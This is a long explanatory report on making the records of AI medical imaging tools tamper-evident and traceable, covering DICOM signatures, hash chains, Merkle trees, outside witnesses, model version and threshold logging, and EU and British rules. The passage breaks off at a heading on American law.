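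A scanner can sign each image as it creates it. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) describes this creator signature as a lifetime check that nobody has altered the pixels. Signing is optional, even for products that support it. The standard also sets a minimum list of fields that the signature has to cover, which includes the pixels, the equipment details and the identifiers of the image, series and study. It does not include the patient's name or number. The result is a mixed sort of protection:

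| What happens after the scanner signs | Does a minimum signature still verify? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a pixel | No |
| Staff correct a misspelled name | Yes |
| Someone puts another patient's name on the scan | Yes |
| Staff move the image to a different study | No, because the study identifier has changed |
| Someone deletes the image | There is nothing left to check |

Leaving the patient's name out of the signature prevents false alarms when the hospital corrects a spelling, but the signature then cannot detect that one patient's name has been swapped for another's. A manufacturer can choose to sign more fields, but a signature on a single file cannot reveal that another file is missing.

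Signatures may be lost as an image moves through a hospital's systems. DICOM allows a system to trim the padding from a text field or write a number in another form, but the hash then no longer matches. Under the 2026 edition of DICOM's rules for handling signatures, a system that passes an image on removes any signature that may have become invalid in this way, then signs whatever it was able to verify when the image arrived. After a few such transfers, an investigator may be relying on the last archive's signature instead of the scanner's.

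DICOM's signature for structured reports would help most with AI. If a system follows the DICOM profile for signing these reports, each report has to include a signature reference or a hash for every image it lists as evidence. A signed report of a lung nodule would then be tied to the exact CT slices the tool listed, and a replaced slice would no longer match. The signature also covers the report's content and the equipment that made it. If a reviewer has marked the report as verified, the signature also covers the reviewer's name and the time. DICOM has another signature for the technician or physician who authorises an image, which would suit a quality checkpoint.

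The 2026 edition of the standard still allows signers to use the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although researchers have made pairs of different files that have the same hash under each function. A hospital that wants signatures should ask for the newer SHA-256. It also has to decide how to issue the certificates that link each key to its owner, because the standard leaves that to local policy.

No one seems to have published a count of hospitals that sign their images. Software for signing them exists, and OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents the creator signature in a widely available DICOM toolkit. Still, until someone has checked, an investigator should expect most archived scans to be unsigned.

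### Audit messages and write-once storage

DICOM also defines a format for audit messages, which record who used health data, when and from where, what they did, and which patient the data belonged to. IHE has a profile for collecting these messages in a central store. DICOM leaves it to local policy and the law to determine which events a product reports, and requires only that the manufacturer list the events its product can detect.

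The message for viewing, changing or deleting images records the user, the patient and the study, but not the individual images. If someone deletes one slice from a CT of 300, the message may show only that a named user deleted something from that study. Deleting the whole study produces a separate message with similar details. Neither message has a dedicated field for a hash of the content, although a manufacturer could put a hash in a field for optional details. IHE's committee saw no clear need for the audit log to distinguish replacement images from originals.

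The image file itself may also show that it was altered. The standard has an optional field for the date and time when an archive last corrected or converted the object, according to the searchable copy published by Innolitics. The field holds only the latest date, so each new entry overwrites the one before.

Audit messages are good evidence of ordinary behaviour. They can show that a clerk opened a neighbour's scan, or that a deletion happened at 3 a.m. They are weaker evidence against the person who runs the audit server, who may be able to delete a message without leaving a noticeable gap.

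Write-once storage is the usual way to keep records from being altered or deleted. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires a medium that cannot be erased, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. Many commercial write-once products are ordinary hard disks with software that refuses to overwrite them, so someone with full administrative rights and access to the disks may be able to bypass the software. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, note that the security of write-only appliances also depends on the appliances working correctly.

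True write-once storage would also prevent routine archive work, such as correcting a patient's name in place or deleting a scan at the end of its retention period. It suits a small log much better than the scans themselves.

### How a hash chain works

A log kept on ordinary disks can still show that it has been altered if each entry depends on all the entries before it. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced this method to prove when a document was written. The method is modeled on the bound laboratory notebook, whose pages are numbered and sewn in so that nobody can easily insert an entry between two others.

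The basic tool is a hash function, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is a 157-megabyte chest CT or a single word. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a scan from its hash, so a hospital can give the hash to an outsider without revealing the images.

To make a chain, the software hashes each record together with the previous chain value:

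h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here is a chain of three runs, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The last column shows the values after someone changes the second record to "bleed suspected".

| Run | Original record | Original chain value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan A, no bleed | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Scan B, no bleed | a940 | 03fd |
| 3 | Scan C, bleed suspected | 5be2 | e816 |

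The third record is the same as before, but its chain value has changed because it depends on the second. Anyone who wrote down "5be2" before the change can tell that the log has been altered. Removing a record or swapping two of them would also change the final value.

In Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamping service, each client sends in the hash of a document and gets back a signed certificate that contains the time and a link to the previous client's request. The service also tells the client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that it contains the first client's hash, and continue along the chain for as long as they like. A dishonest service could still prepare a false chain so long that even the most suspicious investigator would give up before reaching its end.

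If a document may have existed for some time before anyone stamped it, the time-stamp proves only that nobody back-dated it. Someone could run an AI tool five times and log only the result they liked best. Haber and Stornetta suggest making stamping part of the event being recorded. An AI tool could do this by adding MedLog's start and finish messages to the chain as it sends them. The four unwanted runs would then leave start records with no output.

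Schneier and Kelsey took up the problem of an intruder who breaks into the machine that keeps the log. Their method adds a secret key that keeps changing:

1. The logging machine sends a starting key to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest chain value.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one.

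An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key. Because nobody can reverse the hash, the intruder cannot work out the morning's keys or forge the morning's entries. The trusted machine can do both, because it has the starting key and can calculate every later one. If the intruder deletes the morning's entries instead, the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time it receives the log.

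This scheme encrypts the entries and computes the chain from the encrypted text, so a checker can verify the chain without reading about any patient. The trusted machine can also release the keys to particular types of entry, so a hospital could let its AI vendor read the error messages but not the results.

Schneier and Kelsey state that no method can protect entries written after an intruder takes control of the machine, because it will then log whatever the intruder wants. A hospital's own administrator may have had control from the first day and kept a copy of every key, in which case no entry is protected from that person.

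### Checking one record among a million

A plain chain is slow to check. Suppose a log has 1,048,576 records, about two years of runs at Mayo Clinic's rate of 10,000 a week. To connect one record to the latest chain value, an outsider needs either every later record or the hashes of those records. For a randomly chosen record, that averages about half a million hashes, or 17 megabytes. If the outsider needs the records themselves, the hospital also has to hand over the details of hundreds of thousands of other patients.

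A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, called the root, remains. The root depends on every record in the tree.

With eight records, the tree has three levels of pairing. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the hospital supplies the record and three hashes:

1. The outsider hashes record 3 and combines it with the hash of record 4.
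2. The outsider combines the result with the hash for records 1 and 2.
3. The outsider combines that result with the hash for records 5 to 8, and should get the root.

If record 3 has changed, the final value will not match. The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The proof reveals no other patient's record.

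In 2009, Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events. They made the log by repeating four million real events from a university department's computers 20 times. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log would have taken about 800 megabytes with a plain chain, but took about 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their proofs are longer than the simple calculation gives, partly because they also include labels for searching the log.

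The prototype needed few computing resources even then. It added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have handled a week of Mayo's runs in about six seconds. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, or about 170 bytes per event, on top of the log's own 14 gigabytes. At 10,000 runs a week, the tree would grow by less than 90 megabytes a year.

Their main addition was a second kind of proof, which shows that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. If an outsider has Monday's root and Friday's root, the hospital can supply a few hashes from which the outsider can calculate both. If both match, the outsider knows that every entry in Monday's log is still in Friday's, in the same order. Without this proof, the hospital could rewrite Monday's entries before Friday, and each root would still be correct for the log it was calculated from.

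### Why an outsider has to hold the latest value

The chain gives little protection if only the hospital holds it. An administrator who changes record 2 can recalculate every later value, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a million short records. The new chain is consistent, so nobody can detect the change unless someone outside the administrator's control has kept one of the replaced values.

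The hospital therefore needs a witness, which could be another hospital, a professional body or, as Crosby and Wallach suggest for a time-stamping service, a newspaper that prints the root. The witness needs only the root, its date and some assurance that it came from the hospital. At 32 bytes a night, a year of roots would fill less than 12 kilobytes, and the witness would receive no scans or patient records.

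If the hospital sends the root only at midnight, an administrator has until then to rewrite the day's entries. With an AI tool that flags brain bleeds, an error may become obvious within hours, while the entries can still be changed. Sending the root hourly would be safer and would still require almost no resources.

The witness also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest, and conclude that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident. A hospital could keep two versions of its log, show one to a court and the other to an insurer, and send each correct proofs. The court and the insurer would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received. At least one auditor has to be honest, and every root must have some chance of being audited.

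A witness can also lose the hash values. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* notes that the method relies on certain hash values remaining reliably available. A lawsuit may begin years after a scan, so a hospital would be safer using several witnesses and asking them to keep the values for at least as long as it keeps the log.

In a scheme from the 1991 paper, a public formula uses a document's hash to select the witnesses who must sign it, so a forger cannot choose only friends. If half the possible witnesses are dishonest and the formula selects 40, a forger would have to try about 1.1 trillion (2^40) versions of the document before finding one whose witnesses would all cooperate. Few hospital networks have enough members to supply 40 witnesses, but the same method would make it harder for one hospital to arrange a false record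 with a friendly neighbour.

Schneier and Kelsey describe a simpler arrangement in which machines record each other's latest chain values in their own logs. If five hospitals did this every night, an administrator at one of them could not rewrite last month's entries without contradicting the logs at the other four.

### What a verified log can still get wrong

A run that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. If an administrator switches off logging for an hour, the next record follows the last one, and every proof succeeds. Only reconciling the daily counts would reveal the missing hour. Witnesses can help if they also receive those counts, because the hospital can't adjust the witnesses' copies afterwards.

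The chain also preserves entries that were wrong from the start. If the software attaches a result to the wrong patient, the proof shows only that the entry has not changed since that day. Research has shown that attackers can falsify medical scans convincingly, and a hash calculated after the falsification would protect the false scan. The hospital should therefore calculate the hash as early as it can, ideally on the scanner, and again when the AI tool opens the images. If the two values match, the images have not changed in between.

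Even when the check detects a change, the hospital needs a backup to restore the original and the activity log to find out who changed it. Someone also has to judge whether that person was tampering or correcting an error.

### Correcting and deleting scans without breaking the chain

A hospital can keep changing its archive if the chain contains hashes of the scans instead of the scans. It helps to calculate one hash for the pixels and another for the patient details. Each correction then gets its own entry in the log, with the new hashes. An invented example for one CT might look like this:

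| Date | Event | Hash of the pixels | Hash of the patient details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | AI tool receives the scan | 4f2a | 91c0 |
| 9 March 2027 | Clerk corrects the patient's name | 4f2a | d37b |
| 3 January 2035 | Archive deletes the scan because its retention period has ended | None | None |

An investigator in 2030 could calculate both hashes from the archived scan and match them with the entry for March 2027. The pixel hash would also match the entry for January, showing that the tool had received the same image under a different name. This works after a migration only if the software hashes the pixel values themselves, because the new archive may compress them differently even without losing data.

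After 2035 the scan is gone, but the chain can still be verified because the calculation uses only the log's entries. The last entry records why the scan was deleted. If a scan is missing and the log has no such entry, someone should ask why. The entry doesn't need the patient's name, so IHE's reason for deleting the rejection note doesn't apply to it.

Sometimes the hospital also has to delete the log's own records, since these may contain a patient's number or a diagnosis. It can prepare for this by chaining the hash of each record:

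h(i) = H(h(i−1), H(record i))

The hospital can then erase the record and keep its 32-byte hash, and the chain still works. Whether the hash counts as personal data is a legal question. Nobody can read the erased record from the hash, but if a copy of the record turns up elsewhere, an investigator can use the hash to check whether the copy is genuine.

A dishonest hospital might use a clean-up like this to remove an embarrassing record early. Crosby and Wallach's tree can guard against that if each record has an expiry date and each branch has the latest expiry date of any record below it. When the hospital erases a branch, it keeps the branch's hash and date. An auditor can then confirm that every record in the branch had expired, without seeing any of them.

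Crosby and Wallach simulated erasing every event except those from a single computer, which removed 98.1% of the events and 95.1% of the tree. The method works only if the software gave each record the right expiry date. After the erasure, the hospital can no longer produce some proofs about the roots from that period, so witnesses should finish their checks first.

### What a blockchain would add

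Some people have proposed keeping the record of medical images on a blockchain, a hash-chained log shared by several organisations, which each hold a copy and follow rules for agreeing on each new entry. Copying the scans to every organisation would expose patients' data, so a practical design would put only hashes on the blockchain and leave the scans in the hospitals' archives.

Such a system is then close to the witnessed log already described, with the same hashes, links between entries and short proofs. Like that log, a blockchain cannot detect runs that nobody entered or entries that were false from the start.

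In a blockchain, the members have to accept an entry before it counts, so one hospital cannot maintain two versions of the log unless enough of the others cooperate or the system fails. With a witnessed log, the witnesses catch a hospital that shows different versions to different people only when they compare what they received. Blockchain members also hold full copies of the log, which would survive a fire or a ransomware attack at the hospital that wrote it.

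These benefits matter most when several organisations write to one shared record and none trusts any other to run it. A national register to which competing AI vendors and hospitals all added results might be such a case. A hospital that logs its own AI tools is already the natural owner of the log, and needs outsiders only to check that it hasn't altered past entries. It can get backup copies for less than a blockchain would cost, and two or three outside witnesses would catch the rewriting that a blockchain is meant to prevent.

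Erasing a record is harder on a blockchain because every member has to remove its own copy, and the blockchain's rules may not allow it. If a programmer accidentally puts a patient's name in an entry, a hospital with its own log can erase that record and keep the hash, but a hospital on a blockchain may have to persuade all the other members to erase their copies too. For a single hospital's AI log, a Merkle tree with outside witnesses is the better choice.

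## Can the record identify the model that produced a result?

A log entry can be provably unaltered and still identify the model only as "version 3.2". An investigator may need much more than that to work out why the tool gave a particular answer.

Older imaging records did not have this problem. If a radiologist misses a tumour on a mammogram, another radiologist can look for it in the same image years later. The second radiologist needs a good monitor, but not the machine that took the image. Nobody can rerun the first radiologist's judgement, but the signed report records what it was.

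An AI output is the result of a calculation, so in principle someone could repeat it exactly. They would need the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the code that runs it. They would also need the software that resized and cropped the image, the threshold that turned a score into a flag, and hardware that does the arithmetic the same way. The vendor may have replaced any of these since. If the hospital kept the scan but not the output, and the vendor has deleted the old version, nobody can find out what the tool returned.

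### What the DICOM fields can hold

DICOM has fields for some of the details that identify a model version, but not for all of them:

| What to record | Place in a DICOM result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the whole product | Equipment fields | Required in some types of file, optional in others |
| Maker, name and version of each algorithm | List of contributing equipment | Required by AIR |
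| Device UID, an identifier for one piece of software | List of contributing equipment | Required by AIR |
| Unique device identifier, the code regulators use for a product | A field of its own | Optional |
| Settings and threshold | Algorithm parameters, as text | Optional |
| Hash of the weights and software package | No field of its own | A vendor could add it as text |
| Hardware and numerical software | No field of its own | A vendor could add it as text |

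The product and the algorithm need separate entries because they may come from different companies. In an invented example from IHE, one company's platform returns the result of another company's tool, PneumoScan, version 3.1.202006. If the result included only the platform's version, the record would not show that PneumoScan had been updated.

The Device UID is meant to be more specific than a release number, something like a serial number. IHE considers a new one "appropriate" each time the algorithm is updated, but does not require one. A vendor could therefore change the weights, keep the old identifier and still follow the profile.

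DICOM's *TID 4019 Algorithm Identification* (2026), the template for naming an algorithm in a structured report, requires only the algorithm's name and version. The maker and parameters are optional. DICOM's *Algorithm Identification Macro* (2024), a set of fields for other kinds of result, adds the algorithm's family and can also hold parameters as text. Vendors can record the threshold there, but one may write "threshold=0.43" and another "T43", so software would struggle to compare them.

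IHE also left the model's training history and regulatory approval out of the result. An investigator has to look these up elsewhere by the algorithm's name and version, so the version has to be precise.

### What one current product records

A conformance statement lists the DICOM files and fields a manufacturer's product uses. Siemens Healthineers' *DICOM Conformance Statement AI-Rad Companion Brain MR VA61B* (2026) covers a tool that measures brain structures on MRI and outlines bright patches in the white matter, which can be a sign of disease.

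Each result contains the product's version, a serial number for the installation, and a list of the algorithms that contributed to the result. The measuring algorithm's version is a long string that ends in what looks like a build date, 25 April 2025, while the white-matter algorithm's version is "VA10A". Each algorithm has its own Device UID. The statement prints one fixed value for each, so the UID seems to identify the release rather than the copy installed at a particular hospital.

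The product puts these details in its screenshots and PDFs as well as its structured reports. Siemens Healthineers includes them as part of complying with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The structured report also records which algorithms failed and has a field for the reason, although AIR leaves failures to the workflow system.

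Some of the settings are in private fields, which the company defines itself and other vendors' software may ignore. One holds a percentile for the normal range. Two others hold "blend factors", which presumably control how strongly the coloured overlay covers the scan. None of the listed fields holds a hash of the weights. The company also labels the algorithm entries with its own code instead of the standard one AIR specifies, so a search for the standard code would miss them.

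An investigator could use these fields to establish which release produced a result, as long as the company changes the version whenever it changes the weights. The hospital cannot check from the file whether the company does this.

### When the scanner changes and the model does not

The same AI model can behave differently on images from different machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. The AI performed similarly across three manufacturers' machines, but its performance differed between two machine models from one of them, Hologic. It would have recalled 10.9% of women examined on the newer machine model for more tests, compared with 6.3% on the older one. These were different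 women, which may explain part of the gap, but a record that named only the manufacturer would not have shown the difference.

Even the machine's model name may not be enough. Before the Aberdeen trial of Mia, researchers tested the tool on 55,916 of the screening service's examinations from 2016 to 2019. All five mammography machines were the same make and model. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, it would have recommended recalling 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

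The manufacturer used some of the examinations to set a local threshold. This revealed a jump in the recall rate on four of the machines, on a different date for each. The researchers checked the images' DICOM details and found that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had changed Mia. The manufacturer set a separate threshold for each software version.

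| Threshold | Machine software | Share Mia would have recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1117 (preset) | Both versions | 47.7% |
| 0.2938 (first local threshold) | 1.7 | 8.3% to 13.2%, depending on the month |
| 0.2938 (first local threshold) | 1.8 | 23.8% to 38.6%, depending on the month |
| 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8 | Both versions | 13.0% |

The last figure is for the 45,444 examinations that the manufacturer had not used to set the thresholds. The upgrade did not have a similar effect on human readers. The first reader recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women each month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it.

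*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, uses this case to warn hospitals about upgrades, but it reports that the upgrade pushed the recall rate to nearly 50%. That figure is for the preset threshold. With the local threshold, the rate tripled, and the highest monthly rate was 38.6%.

Suppose one of these examinations scored 0.35. With the final thresholds, Mia would recommend recall if the image came from a machine running software version 1.7, but not if the machine ran version 1.8. The model and the score are the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the threshold and the machine's software version to explain the different advice.

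The choice of threshold also affects which cancers the tool catches. Routine screening had found cancers in 303 of the 45,444 examinations. Mia would have flagged 298 of those 303 with the preset threshold and 277 with the final ones. The record has to include the threshold to show why the tool did not flag the 21 examinations that it would have flagged only with the preset threshold.

The researchers found the cause because the archived images contained the machine's software version. A run log that points to the scan should therefore also record the machine's make, model and software version, in case the hospital deletes the scan. If separate software processes the images before they reach the AI, the log should include that software's version too. These details would take up perhaps a hundred characters per run.

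### When the threshold changes and the version does not

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's tool at two London screening services, where its results did not affect patients' care. They had set the initial thresholds with data from 2016, and in the 2023 trial the tool recalled too many women. After about two weeks they adjusted the thresholds, and the tool's recall rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10% at the other.

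A log that recorded only "version 1.2" would show this fall but not its cause. A later reader might conclude that the patients had changed, which could be partly true, because the women attending varied a lot from week to week. If each entry also recorded the threshold and the raw score, an analyst could apply the old threshold to the later examinations and calculate how much of the fall came from the threshold change.

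### When the model changes

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that finds lung nodules on CT and measures their volume. Soon after the update, staff noticed differences in the number and size of the nodules it reported. The department audited scans that both versions had analysed. The versions reported different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed by enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients.

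A small difference between versions can matter because follow-up rules have cut-offs. British guidelines generally recommend no follow-up for a nodule smaller than 80 cubic millimetres. If one version measures a nodule at 75 cubic millimetres and the other at 85, only the second measurement would generally lead to another scan.

Updates can also make a nodule appear to grow. Suppose the old version measures a nodule at 100 cubic millimetres in January, and the new version measures it at 130 in July. British guidelines treat an increase of 25% or more as growth, so the nodule would count as growing even if its size had not changed. A radiologist who can see that the two measurements came from different versions can run the new version on the January scan before deciding whether the nodule has grown.

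The College does not name the tool or give the number of scans in the audit, so the percentages may not apply to other tools. The audit also compared the versions only with each other, so it cannot show which was right.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) also had the diagnoses. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial tool, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. The tool rates each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer.

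| Cancers with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Found between screening rounds | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |

The newer version did better on the cancers that screening had found, but no better on those that appeared between rounds. If a hospital pooled results from both versions without recording the version, it would see the percentage for screen-detected cancers rise and might credit better images or a change in its patients. Similar totals can also hide changes in individual cases, because the 89 cancers in the bottom row need not all be among the same 90.

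Larsen and colleagues could make this comparison because they had the images and access to both versions. A hospital that wants to compare two versions has to do it before the vendor withdraws the older one.

### Keeping the output or rerunning the model

The stored output is the best evidence of what the tool returned at the time. Rerunning the old version can help answer other questions, such as whether the tool would have found a tumour if someone had corrected a wrong label. Running the current version can only show what today's tool returns for the scan. If it finds a tumour in a scan from five years ago, that is no evidence that the old version found it too.

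A rerun may not match the original, even with the same weights and code. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the sums can affect the answer. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

- If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8. Adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

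Real computers keep many more digits, but a model performs millions or billions of such operations. Graphics chips do many of them at once, and the order can differ between chips, between software libraries and sometimes between runs on the same chip. The effect on the final score is usually tiny, but it matters when the score is very close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4319, a score of 0.43192 on one machine and 0.43188 on another would produce opposite advice.

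An investigator should therefore compare scores as well as flags, and expect small differences. Recording the chip and the versions of the numerical software would make a close match more likely. Vendors can package a model's code and libraries together, which preserves most of the software but not the chip.

A bigger obstacle is that the old version may no longer exist. The Siemens Healthineers product can run in the cloud, on a local device connected to the cloud, or on the hospital's own system. When a tool runs in the cloud, the vendor can replace the model, and the hospital never has a copy of the old one. Even a copy on the hospital's own computers may stop working when the licence ends or the operating system changes.

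Vendors are usually unwilling to hand over the weights, because a competitor who obtained them could copy the product. A hospital's contract could instead require the vendor to keep every version it has used on the hospital's patients for as long as the hospital keeps the results, and to rerun a version on request. Alternatively, the contract could have an independent company hold sealed copies and release them only under agreed conditions, such as a court order or the vendor's bankruptcy.

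Either arrangement works better if the log contains a hash of the weights and software for each run. Years later, an expert could hash the version the vendor supplies and check it against the log, without the hospital receiving the weights. If nobody kept that version, it cannot be recovered from the hash. With a cloud tool, the vendor calculates the hash, so the hospital has to trust that it belongs to the model that ran.

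The hospital can partly test that trust by sending the tool the same set of old scans every week and comparing the scores. If the scores change by more than rounding would explain, something in the tool is different, whether or not the vendor announced an update. A test set of 50 head CTs would probably miss a change that affected only children or one unusual kind of bleed, so this test can only supplement recording the version.

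### What change control plans leave out

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can make such a change without applying again if it described the change in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

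A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for a lung nodule tool might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on more scans or support a new CT scanner, if the new version meets set targets in testing. Using the tool to diagnose a different disease would probably fall outside the plan and need its own clearance.

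This is a sensible way to deal with problems like the one in Aberdeen, because a manufacturer with a suitable plan could adjust its tool to new scanner software without a long wait. But one clearance may then cover many model versions. The FDA's guidance also allows for plans in which a manufacturer adapts the device differently at different sites, so two hospitals could use the same product under the same clearance and get different results from the same scan.

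The FDA recommends that manufacturers inform users about updates, for example in release notes. A plan describes the changes a manufacturer may make and release notes describe those it has made, but neither records the version, threshold and scanner software used for a particular patient's result. An investigator could try to infer the version from the scan date, but would need to know exactly when the update reached that hospital.

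### What the British inventory leaves out

Britain has a separate duty for hospitals. Since 1 October 2024, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists lists the five details it must contain:

- the name of the software company
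- the brand name
- the current software version
- the year of the original installation
- the year in which the current version was installed for clinical use

If a manufacturer announces a fault in version 2.1, the hospital can check its inventory to see whether it has that version. The inventory is much less useful for investigating a past result. Suppose the hospital replaced version 2.0 with version 2.1 in June 2026, and the entry now reads "version 2.1, installed 2026". Either version could have analysed a scan from 2026, but only an earlier copy of the inventory would list version 2.0.

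The required details also exclude the threshold and the software on the scanners. The duty applies only to tools for imaging that uses ionising radiation, such as X-rays, CT and mammograms. A hospital would not have to list tools for MRI or ultrasound, including the Siemens Healthineers brain tool, though the College suggests that departments list them anyway.

A hospital could make its inventory far more useful by adding a row with the exact date and time of every change to a tool, a threshold or a scanner's software, instead of overwriting the old row. AIR results already include the time the analysis started, so an investigator could look up what was in use at that moment. This lookup would be unreliable for a cloud tool if the vendor moved its servers to a new version gradually over several days. For those tools, the record of each run has to include the version.

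## What privacy and retention rules require and forbid

A run record that identifies the model version, the threshold and the scanner also contains a patient's health data, and often data about a member of staff. The hospital therefore needs a legal reason to keep the record and a date when it will stop keeping it. The European Union (EU), the United States and Britain each require parts of such a record, but none seems to require a complete one.

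### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest product rules on systems it classes as high-risk. An imaging tool is in that class if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists what the logs have to help people do:

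- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- carry out the manufacturer's post-market monitoring
- monitor the system in use, which is the hospital's job

The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A vendor could argue that start times, errors and version numbers are enough, and leave out the raw score and the threshold.

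Both manufacturers and the organisations that use their systems, such as hospitals, must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for manufacturers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it for organisations that use the system.

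The six-month minimum is short for imaging. In the invented MedLog record, the biopsy that revealed the missed cancer came eight months after the scan. Britain invites most women for breast screening every three years, so a cancer the tool missed may not be found until long after the minimum has passed. The wording about the intended purpose is a good argument for keeping a screening tool's logs for at least one full screening round, but neither article sets a longer period.

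Both duties also apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If a tool runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor may hold the only log, in which case the hospital has nothing to keep. A hospital that wants the entries for longer should require the vendor to send it a copy of each one.

### When the duty starts

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

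If a tool is already on the market on that date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A public hospital might count as a public authority and a private clinic probably would not, so whether an old tool has to meet the 2030 deadline could depend on which customers its manufacturer intended it for.

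The Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, where another product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. If it limits the logging duties, a manufacturer could be exempt from building a log. The hospital would still have to keep any logs the tool produced, but there might be none. The EU's medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products but seems to have no general rule that software must record each event, so it would be hard to argue that this law already covers logging.

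A larger change is under negotiation. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members certify medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

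National governments may resist the move. The *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, reports that the Council, which represents those governments, insisted during the Omnibus talks on keeping devices under both laws. The Parliament had wanted a single set of rules.

The Omnibus has already made a similar move for machinery. It required the Commission to write new safety requirements that reflect parts of the AI Act, including the log-keeping duty in Article 19. If the device reform includes a similar clause, manufacturers will still have to keep logs. Without one, a hospital would depend mainly on its contract with the vendor.

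### What the GDPR limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any log that can be linked to a patient. It prohibits using health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include providing care, managing health services, ensuring the quality and safety of care and medical devices, and dealing with legal claims. A hospital can usually rely on one of these instead of asking each patient for consent.

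Even with an exception, the hospital has to follow the GDPR's general principles. Data minimisation means limiting the data to what the purpose requires. An error log needs a way to find the scan, such as a patient number or study identifier, and may well need the raw score, but it does not need the patient's address. Storage limitation means keeping data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The chance that entries might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep ten years of them, and a plan to check each screening result against cancers diagnosed in the next three years is a much better one.

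Patients can ask a hospital to erase their data, but the right has exceptions for legal duties, public health and legal claims. If a national law requires the hospital to keep a scan for ten years, a patient cannot have it erased after two. A log that the hospital keeps by choice is less protected from erasure requests, so the hospital should write down the log's purpose before the first request arrives.

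Patients can also ask for corrections. If a tool wrongly reported a brain bleed, the hospital can correct the patient record and add a note to the log. It can leave the tool's original output in the log unchanged because the tool did report a bleed.

Under an article that the Omnibus added to the AI Act, a hospital may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check a tool for bias against some groups, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The hospital may not pass data collected under this article to anyone else, including the vendor. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so the data cannot serve as a permanent audit trail.

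### What American law requires

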